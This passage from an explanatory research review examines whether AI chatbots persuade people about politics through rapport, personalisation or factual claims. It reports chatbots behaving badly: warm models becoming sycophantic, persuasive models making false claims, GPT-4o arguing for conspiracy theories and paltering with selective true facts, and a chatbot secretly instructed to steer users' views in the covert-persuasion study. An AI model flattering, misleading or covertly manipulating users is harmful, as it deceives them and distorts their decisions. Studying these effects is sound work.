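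The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. The listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the subject, but the story was just as persuasive without the listening.

This result counts against the first and third explanations in the table, because people thought more highly of the persuader but were no easier to persuade. It also counts slightly against the strictest form of the information view, because what worked was a story about one person. The experiment doesn't show that a rude canvasser would do as well, since a canvasser who skips the special listening technique may still be pleasant.

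Texts between friends are better evidence for the relationship view. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, users of the app Outvote put their contacts in a queue and texted them reminders to vote. In queues of five or more, the app had a 5% chance of skipping each contact. Using these random skips, Schein, Vafa and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* that a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 15.3). In the same election, ordinary political texts raised turnout by 0.25 points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*.

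The interval is wide because skipping a contact often made no difference. Users gave up on long queues, so only 29% of the contacts whom the app had not skipped received a message. Another 13% of the skipped contacts received one anyway, for instance because the user queued them again. The researchers had to allow for this:

effect of a text = difference in turnout ÷ difference in the share who got a text

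With these figures, the denominator is 0.29 − 0.13 = 0.16, and dividing by it makes any error in the turnout figures about six times as large. Schein and colleagues reduced the problem by focusing on contacts near the front of the queues, whom users were more likely to reach. Even the lower end of their interval is nearly five times the effect of an ordinary political text.

About 98% of the messages used the app's default wording or something very close to it. Eloquence can't explain the result, so the sender presumably mattered. But the study measured turnout, and most of the messages took no side, so they gave recipients no argument to resist. Recipients may have been more likely to read a text from a friend, or expected the friend to ask later whether they had voted. The friendships also long predated the experiment. Ten minutes of good listening can't reproduce that history, though six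 months with a companion app might reproduce some of it.

### Short conversations with chatbots

An LLM can imitate some of a deep canvasser's methods, but it has no life of its own to tell true stories about. In the 19-model experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the chatbot to try either deep canvassing or moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the other person already holds. Both instructions did significantly worse than simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. This might be because a chatbot that spends its turns asking questions has less room to make claims.

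There was a similar result for human persuaders in their contest with AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on telling stories, appealing to the other person's values, or asking questions and listening. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison was not randomized. Still, a large advantage from rapport would probably have shown up in so many conversations.

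The AI also didn't need to seem human to be persuasive. Slowing it down and shortening its replies led participants to rate it 7.5 points more human-like, but made it less persuasive. These conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI, so conversation length doesn't explain the difference in persuasiveness.

In the fundraising experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, which seems to support the view that rapport makes AI more persuasive. But they also rated it higher on all 14 statements about its methods of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who felt convinced gave it higher marks for everything.

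The case for personalisation is also weak. Across three methods in the 19-model experiments, it added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. The simplest method gave the chatbot the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. Ruth's companion would have similar information in its notes, and this is much more useful than her age or party. Personalisation may have added so little because people also give their reasons during the conversation, so a chatbot that didn't already know about Ruth's mother and the pharmacy could find out with one question.

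Other studies disagree about personalisation, and *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reviews several of them. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 persuaded people better than humans did when it had personal information about them. In an analysis they ran after three experiments, Lin and colleagues ranked personalisation as the most effective of their chatbots' strategies, but every conversation in those experiments had been personalised, so they had no comparison group. They added one in a fourth experiment and found no significant difference.

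Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which varied a chatbot's warmth and its use of personal references separately. The 407 UK participants read about Harborview, an invented city that faces flooding. Experts had listed the risks of a new flood barrier and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned the chatbot, which used the same prepared arguments with everyone to claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

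The warm versions opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emojis. The versions with personal references explained each point through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might have read a comparison between flood sensors and heart monitors.

The plain chatbot, with neither warmth nor personal references, reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding either feature alone made the chatbot about 7 points less persuasive. With both, it was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a gap that could be due to chance, rather than the roughly 14 points expected if the two losses had added up. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background suit a friendly chatbot but seem out of place coming from a neutral one.

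The two losses need replication before anyone relies heavily on them. The experiment could reliably detect effects of a single feature only if they were about a third larger than the ones it found. The personal references also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When the analysis controlled for length and readability, neither loss was statistically significant, although the interaction between warmth and personal references remained.

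The results on trust help distinguish between the first two explanations. The more people trusted the chatbot's competence, the further they moved away from the experts, while those with more emotional trust, who felt more comfortable relying on it, moved less. Since participants rated their trust only after deciding, some may have judged the chatbot competent because it had just convinced them. Neither warmth nor personal references had a detectable effect on either kind of trust or on decisions. With every version of the chatbot, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

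Sharing a political identity is a stronger reason to like someone than emojis or phrases like "Great question." *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of shared political identity in an experiment with 1,983 Americans. Each participant chose a political issue that mattered to them and explained their position. A chatbot then presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed, for up to four exchanges. The researchers varied party and position independently, which is hard to do with human partners because people's opinions usually align closely with their party.

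Kim and colleagues found no evidence that a chatbot from participants' own party changed their opinions when it disagreed with them, as it should have if shared identity made arguments more persuasive. People who talked to this chatbot felt 2.3 points less warm towards their own party than people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants made them feel 4.3 points warmer towards that party and think that its members' views were much closer to their own.

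Most of these effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least a month later. The only one that remained was that people who had talked with a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still thought the party's members were further from them on the issue. So a few messages from a chatbot that was openly an AI had a lasting effect on what people thought others believed, without detectably changing anyone's own position. This fits the shared-discussion view better than the relationship view.

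The experiment was not a strong test of persuasion, because people had picked issues they cared about, and opinions on those are probably hard to change. But it did show a drawback of disagreement, since people found conversations that went against their expectations less satisfying. That is a problem for a persuader who needs them to come back.

### Weeks of conversation

Two trials followed people long enough to see a relationship with an AI begin. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

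People felt closer to the chatbot each day, whichever version they had. They also considered it more competent and useful, and said they were more likely to take its advice. Memory and profiles made no detectable difference to closeness. On the first day, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take advice than people with the plain one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know somebody before any rapport exists. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference instead.

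Closeness and willingness to take advice rose together, as the relationship view predicts. But perceived competence also rose, so the trial can't show whether closeness or competence made the advice more welcome, or whether people just got used to the routine. At the end, participants also received suggestions from the AI for unusual ways to use a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used the personalised versions accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did.

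The second trial varied how strongly an LLM behaved as if it were seeking a relationship with the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal calculations that corresponded to this behaviour, which it expressed through humour, displays of emotion and interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to create five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. This method let them set the strength precisely, and users could not change it through conversation.

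| Outcome, 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2, not significant |

The warm versions made people feel much better understood but only slightly more reliant on the AI. The measure of reliance also included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, so the effect on following its advice may be even smaller. If feeling understood strongly influenced what people do, we might expect a larger difference in reliance.

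The effect on disclosure was small, and people's comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all the versions. An operator who wants Ruth's notes may not need her to like the chatbot, because people seem willing to confide in a fairly cold one. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, though, people using the version with memory did seem to share personal details at a faster rate as the days went by.

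About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same month, participants grew sadder at the end of the week's conversations and felt less understood.

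Someone who misses a chatbot will probably open it again, even if she no longer enjoys it much. This supports the fifth explanation, in which rapport mainly gives people more occasions to talk to the chatbot. The trial couldn't test this directly, because it paid people to attend every session. But people who used the warm versions were more likely to say they would seek an AI's company in future.

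Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell for the warmest version. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking over time, with the typical 2025 model already fairly close to the peak. So companies can make their chatbots more attractive by making them friendlier only up to a point, but ordinary chatbots may already produce much of the attachment that worries Harari.

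Memory again had little effect. People noticed it, and it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, but it had no detectable effect on most outcomes. Warm versions without memory still seemed more personalised than cold ones, which suggests some of the feeling of being known comes from tone.

### Flattery and existing opinions

Kirk and colleagues found that their warm chatbots were also more sycophantic, agreeing with users more often when agreement wasn't warranted. On a standard test, sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though the test covered a somewhat wider range of settings than participants used. This is a problem for any theory that rapport leads to persuasion, because a chatbot that agrees with a user's opinion can't also talk the user out of it.

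Instead, it may harden her opinion, as a companion designed to keep her attention might. If it praises her concern for old people and adds two more reasons to oppose the closure, she now has what looks like a second, well-informed source that agrees with her. But the chatbot would have found reasons for the opposite view just as readily.

Experiments on political conversations support this. Steve Rathje and colleagues state their finding in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites their work as evidence that ordinary chatbots raise users' confidence by agreeing with them, and tests the idea on a task with a right answer. In the task, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot whose feedback either tended to confirm their guess or could prove it wrong.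 Researchers can easily identify overconfidence in such tasks by checking whether the person found the rule, but they have no such check for opinions about immigration.

Something similar seems to happen in private quarrels. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had about 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with an AI that either took their side or didn't. The AI that took their side made people less inclined to repair the relationship. A voter whose chatbot keeps telling her she is right about the cyclists might likewise see less reason to hear them out, though the experiment didn't test political disputes.

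The usual measure of persuasion can miss this kind of influence. Take two invented users, one who supports the closure at 70 out of 100 and one who opposes it at 30. After a month of agreement from their chatbots, they are at 78 and 22:

average before = (70 + 30) ÷ 2 = 50
average after = (78 + 22) ÷ 2 = 50

The average opinion hasn't moved, although the gap between opinions has grown from 40 points to 56. Researchers have to measure how extreme and how certain people's opinions are, as well as which way the average moves.

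The comparison group also matters. If people end up more extreme after talking with a flattering chatbot than after talking with a critical one, the flattery may have hardened their views or the criticism may have softened them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by including a neutral AI, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and in some of its studies a challenging one too. Its title suggests another way AI flattery could harden opinions. If people find other humans harder work after weeks of easy agreement from a chatbot, they may talk to them less and so encounter less disagreement.

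Flattery could still help a campaign. In the petition experiments, signing rose mostly among people who already supported the cause. A campaign that needs its supporters to vote may therefore benefit from a chatbot that makes them more confident in their views, even if it never persuades any opponents.

To change an opponent's mind, an operator could have the companion agree with Ruth about her sister, her job and the cyclists, and disagree only about the vote. The agreement might make her trust it more. Yazan and colleagues cite *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), in which Eder, Lechner and Jakesch found that people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions. It is less clear whether that trust would survive a disagreement. Ruth might think that a friend who is usually on her side must have a good reason, or she might feel betrayed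 and wonder who is paying for the app.

### An experiment on attachment

Most of the persuasion experiments pair strangers for a few minutes. They are good evidence that quick rapport adds little to persuasion, but they provide little evidence about the effect of months of attachment. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own contest and note that persuaders whom people already know and trust might do better than strangers. Velez and colleagues' test of covert persuasion over eight weeks is a partial exception. The relationship trials lasted days or weeks, but their main results concern closeness, advice and wellbeing, not political opinions.

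Kirk and colleagues came close to testing whether rapport makes AI more persuasive. Half of their participants discussed British policies with an AI that argued in favour, and rated their support before and after each conversation. Comparing how these ratings changed with the warm and cold versions, week by week, would show whether persuasion grows with attachment. The comparison would still have a weakness, because a warm model may also use different arguments or concede sooner.

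A better test would hold the arguments fixed and vary who delivers them:

1. Researchers give several thousand people a chatbot to use as they like for six months. They tell everyone that it may at some point argue for a political position.
2. Each person gets either a warm companion or a businesslike assistant at random. Both have the same memory, and neither discusses the issue that the researchers will test.
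3. In the final week, a chatbot makes the case for one side of a local ballot measure, chosen at random. For some people it is the chatbot they know. For others it is an unfamiliar one with the first chatbot's notes, or an unfamiliar one without them. A control group has an ordinary chat with no political case.
4. Every persuading chatbot draws on the same ten checked claims and sends the same number of messages, though it may choose which claims to stress.
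5. A separate survey asks for people's opinions the next day and again three months later.

Two subtractions then separate explanations that a real companion app combines:

effect of the relationship = familiar chatbot − unfamiliar chatbot with notes
effect of personalisation = unfamiliar chatbot with notes − unfamiliar chatbot without notes

Suppose the familiar chatbot moves opinion by 11 points, an unfamiliar one with notes by 9, and an unfamiliar one without notes by 8.5. The relationship would then add 2 points and the notes half a point. Researchers could compare warm companions with businesslike assistants to see whether the 2 points came from affection or just familiarity. They could survey people before the final week, with separate questions about liking, perceived competence and feeling understood. They could also record how often people chose to open the chatbot, to see how many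 more chances a campaign would get to persuade an attached user.

The size of such an experiment is manageable. If opinions after the conversation have an SD of 15 points once the analysis allows for people's starting views, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference is:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 15 ÷ 2)² ≈ 880

The 2.8 comes from the usual standards for significance and power. Four groups would need about 3,500 people to finish the study, roughly twice as many as completed the four-week trial. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 14,000. If rapport doubled a chatbot's persuasive effect, a much smaller study would detect it.

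An average could still miss what Harari fears most, a strong effect on a few lonely or unstable people. If one person in a hundred were that susceptible, a group of 880 would include only about nine, so researchers would need to count the people whose views changed most in each group as well as compare the averages. They would also face an ethical problem, because the people most likely to be this susceptible are those whom careful researchers would screen out or withdraw early.

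## Whether the persuasive claims are true

If chatbots persuade mainly through the claims they make, and warmth adds little, then the accuracy of those claims largely determines whether voters who talk politics with them end up better or worse informed. In the largest set of experiments, about four in five claims were true. But that share fell when researchers made the chatbots more persuasive, and participants hardly noticed the drop in accuracy.

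### How researchers checked the claims

The chatbots in the 19-model experiments made 466,769 checkable claims, far too many for human fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore automated the work:

1. GPT-4o read each message and listed the claims that somebody could check.
2. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to any sources it used.
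3. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

Two professional fact-checkers then reviewed 198 of the messages. Their claim counts correlated with the automated counts at 0.87, and their accuracy scores correlated with the automated scores at 0.84.

Those high correlations show that humans and software ranked the messages similarly, but their scores could still differ. If the software had marked every message 10 points too low, the correlation would be unchanged and many more claims would fall below 50. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to raise a correlation because blatant falsehoods are easy to tell from solid facts. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how well the method worked on other models. Comparisons between two sets of instructions for the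 same model are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate, and the average score was 77. Accuracy dropped when the researchers told the most persuasive models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the same instruction that made chatbots most persuasive:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use information | Accurate claims with other instructions |
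|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

Newer and larger models were not reliably more accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the second study, GPT-4.5 was about as inaccurate as a model that runs on a laptop. Its share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

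In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Those conversations also contained about four times as many claims, so the number of false ones rose much more than the percentage suggests:

most persuasive: 22.1 claims × 29.7% ≈ 6.6 inaccurate and 15.5 accurate
average: 5.6 claims × 16.0% ≈ 0.9 inaccurate and 4.7 accurate

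People in the most persuasive conversations heard roughly seven times as many false claims, but also more than three times as many true ones. Whether they were better informed afterwards depends on which claims they believed and remembered.

### Whether false claims persuade better

Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies aren't more compelling than the truth, and that a chatbot that needs enough facts will eventually "run out of good ones". On this view, inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, and accuracy should fall fastest on subjects with few good facts, such as an obscure local ballot measure. Another possible explanation for the pattern, which Rand rejects, is that false claims are more persuasive, since a chatbot can invent exactly the evidence its argument needs.

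Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

This fits Rand's explanation, but it is a weak test because the model barely fabricated more than before. The increase of 2.5 percentage points amounts to half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. If a true claim added 0.3 points of persuasion and a false one added twice that, the extra fabrication would have added 0.15 points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

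Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. In the later contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Replacing a true claim with a false one therefore probably neither helps nor hurts an operator's efforts to persuade, which leaves the operator little reason to pay for fact-checking.

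The link between persuasion and inaccuracy isn't fixed. Training open models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

### Chatbots arguing for the right and the left

Lin and colleagues explicitly instructed the chatbots in their election experiments to remain truthful, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai note that this difference held across countries and models.

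Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information models contain. If the training text has fewer accurate arguments for one candidate, a model arguing for that candidate will run out of them sooner. The text might also contain more false claims by the candidate's supporters, which the model would tend to repeat. Three elections are too few to tell whether the cause is right-wing politics in general or something specific to Trump, Poilievre and Nawrocki.

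Another possible explanation is bias in the fact-checking, which an LLM also did. If it relied on left-leaning sources, it might rate right-wing claims as less accurate than they are. Its ratings agreed closely with those of human fact-checkers, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole gap, but the humans could have shared it. The 19-model experiments balanced their policies between liberal and conservative positions. If the models there also made more false claims when arguing for conservative positions, the three politicians could not be the whole explanation.

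The inaccuracy gave the right no obvious advantage. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot gave voters less accurate information than the pro-Harris chatbot did, and it also moved its opponents less.

### What listeners notice

In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). People's feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

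Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Voters could not have identified the accurate models by how honest a conversation felt.

This is a problem for Stafford's argument that people will trust chatbots less if chatbots invent facts, because people have to notice the inventions first. Participants in a paid study have little reason to look anything up, and someone making a real decision might be more careful. News reports could also expose an unreliable chatbot, as they sometimes expose an unreliable newspaper. But a review of 24 randomised trials with over 33,000 participants, which EU DisinfoLab summarises, also found that people often consider false AI-written text more credible than truthful information.

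### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories make a useful test because researchers know which side the evidence favours for many of them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo received this explanation as the opening message, along with a rating of how strongly the person believed the theory, and tried to talk them out of it.

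Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80% sure to 64%. The effect was still present two months later. According to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a later check of a sample of the chatbot's arguments found 99% of them true.

*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening criteria in the paper differed from those in its analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers say their corrected analysis gives results of similar size in the same direction. The journal was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political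 scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the finding in two independent experiments. The main result therefore looks sound, even if some of its figures change.

Later experiments found similar effects on harder subjects. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports this effect among 1,224 Americans who believed such theories. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. A conversation with AI reduced their confidence in that claim more than a plain statement that it was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked about as well as tailoring the information to their claims.

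Chatbots may be less able to debunk a theory about a very recent event, because their training text predates it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment that began about a week after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in July 2024. Half of the participants discussed conspiracy theories about the shooting with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a quarter received written information, and a quarter debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can reduce belief in a new theory before it becomes entrenched.

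The facts seem to matter more than who delivers them. Jillian Fisher, an expert on AI and society, suspects that facts from chatbots persuade because people regard machines as less fallible than humans. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with 955 people, the chatbot was about equally persuasive whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert. *Just the facts* reports a comparison of eight versions of the debunking conversation, in which most of the changes made little difference.

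Chatbots can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. The first of three experiments used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

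| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing against, 0 to 100 | Change when arguing for | Average accuracy score, against and for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.7 points | 79 and 70 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 89 and 77 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | −11.2 | +4.8 | 91 and 90 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it reduced it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may refuse to argue for conspiracy theories more often. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the arguments as stronger, and more of the information as new to them, than people who heard the case against one. Both groups considered the chatbot equally unbiased, but trust in AI rose more among those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory.

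After participants heard an AI argue for a theory, the researchers told them the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its specific false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. But ordinary users get no such correction. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone straight away, the experiments can't show whether the false beliefs would have lasted two months, as the effects of debunking did.

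Very large changes were also more common toward the evidence than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one. The evidence may therefore have some advantage that doesn't show up in the averages.

### How a chatbot can mislead with true claims

The instruction to be accurate worked partly by making GPT-4o change sides. In about 15% of conversations it failed to argue for the conspiracy theory, often because it started to and then talked itself out of the theory as it listed accurate facts. Those conversations reduced belief by 14.4 points, which pulls down the average in the table. The effect of the conversations in which GPT-4o did argue for the theory must therefore have been larger:

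(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 8 points

A chatbot using mostly accurate claims still had about two thirds of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as the reply about the carbon tax did. A chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory could describe real cases in which a government lied about a secret programme, then leave the reader to conclude that it is lying again.

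Having to be accurate limits a chatbot less in ordinary politics than in arguing for a conspiracy theory. A chatbot arguing that the moon landing was fake soon runs short of true claims that help, but there are good factual arguments for and against most policies. Suppose ten cities have closed their main shopping streets to cars, and shops' sales rose in seven and fell in three. A chatbot arguing against another such closure tells Ruth only about the three, with correct figures and links. Every claim is true, but Ruth now thinks that closing a street usually hurts its shops.

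An opposing agent could tell her about the other seven, so she would have all ten. But she might talk with only one agent, or lose track if both send her dozens of figures. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most.

### What people learn from chatbots

A chatbot that isn't arguing for a side may be less likely to present facts selectively. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) reported in *PNAS Nexus* that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Web search is a sensible comparison because many voters who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure would otherwise have looked it up online. For voters who would otherwise have watched a misleading campaign advertisement, the chatbot could be a clear improvement.

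Tests of how chatbots handle false stories have had mixed results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not spreading them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation even after it had published corrections.

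Asking people whether they learned something is not enough to show that they did. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that offered voting advice generally said they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But people in the contest with human persuaders also felt they had learned a lot from false claims. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) more usefully measures changes in political knowledge separately from changes in people's confidence in their understanding, which would reveal whether a chatbot raised confidence without raising knowledge.

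The same approach could show whether a persuasive chatbot informs people. Researchers could randomly assign voters to an agent arguing for the street closure, an agent arguing against it, or an unrelated chat, and allow both agents to use only true claims. They would then ask everyone in how many of the ten cities sales fell. If both agents brought people closer to the correct answer of three than the unrelated chat did, the persuasion would have informed them, whichever way they voted. If the agent against the closure left people guessing eight, it would have misled them even though its claims were true.

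## How often persuasion happens in ordinary use

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside a study, a voter could start the conversation by asking a chatbot about an election, a company could have its chatbot bring up politics while helping with something else, or a campaign could have an AI agent write to voters.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

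Velez and colleagues tested what a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. They built a chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations. In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

For the first four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. People who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

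| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly argued against their view of universal basic income | About autumn |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against their view of universal basic income |

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally when people talk about jobs or money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it, as a response to the job losses their products cause.

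For participants who opposed a basic income, the chatbot's secret instruction was to "gently guide the conversation toward supporting it". For supporters, the instruction was the opposite. The chatbot could raise the idea at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if the user was already discussing something like taxes, automation or poverty. If an opponent asked for help comparing two job offers, for example, the chatbot might compare them and then mention that a regular payment to everyone would make it easier to turn down bad work. A second model checked each mention and deleted closing paragraphs in which it seemed forced.

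All participants could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations with the chatbot on any subject. Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the idea of a basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. This raised the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with these additions, the chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

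| Outcome | Eight covert weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the expected direction. They also asked one question about basic income every week. None of the weekly surveys showed a significant effect, and the estimates did not grow over time, though they should have if small effects added up.

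### Why the covert effect was so small

Part of the explanation is that many people never received the message. Among those who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Assuming that the instruction had no influence on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was:

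0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. If rarity explained the whole gap, the people reached would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the average for the covert group would have been:

0.36 × 0.51 ≈ 0.18 SD

The actual average was less than a fifth of that, so the covert message must also have been weaker when it did appear. It was shorter, with the sentences about basic income totaling a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

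Forgetting probably matters too, because the overt group answered the survey right after its conversation, while many in the covert group had last seen the idea weeks before. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people who had talked about a relevant subject in the 24 hours before the final survey. After correcting for exposure, they found a covert effect of 0.14 SD in this group, about two fifths of the overt effect. The group wasn't random, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from people who discuss recipes. But the figure is roughly what we would expect on the information view. The chatbot delivered about a quarter of the words, so its effect should be somewhat more than a quarter of the overt effect if the earliest claims add the most.

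Hearing the argument more often did not seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. Because even that group averaged fewer than two such conversations, this result is weak evidence of what daily repetition would do.

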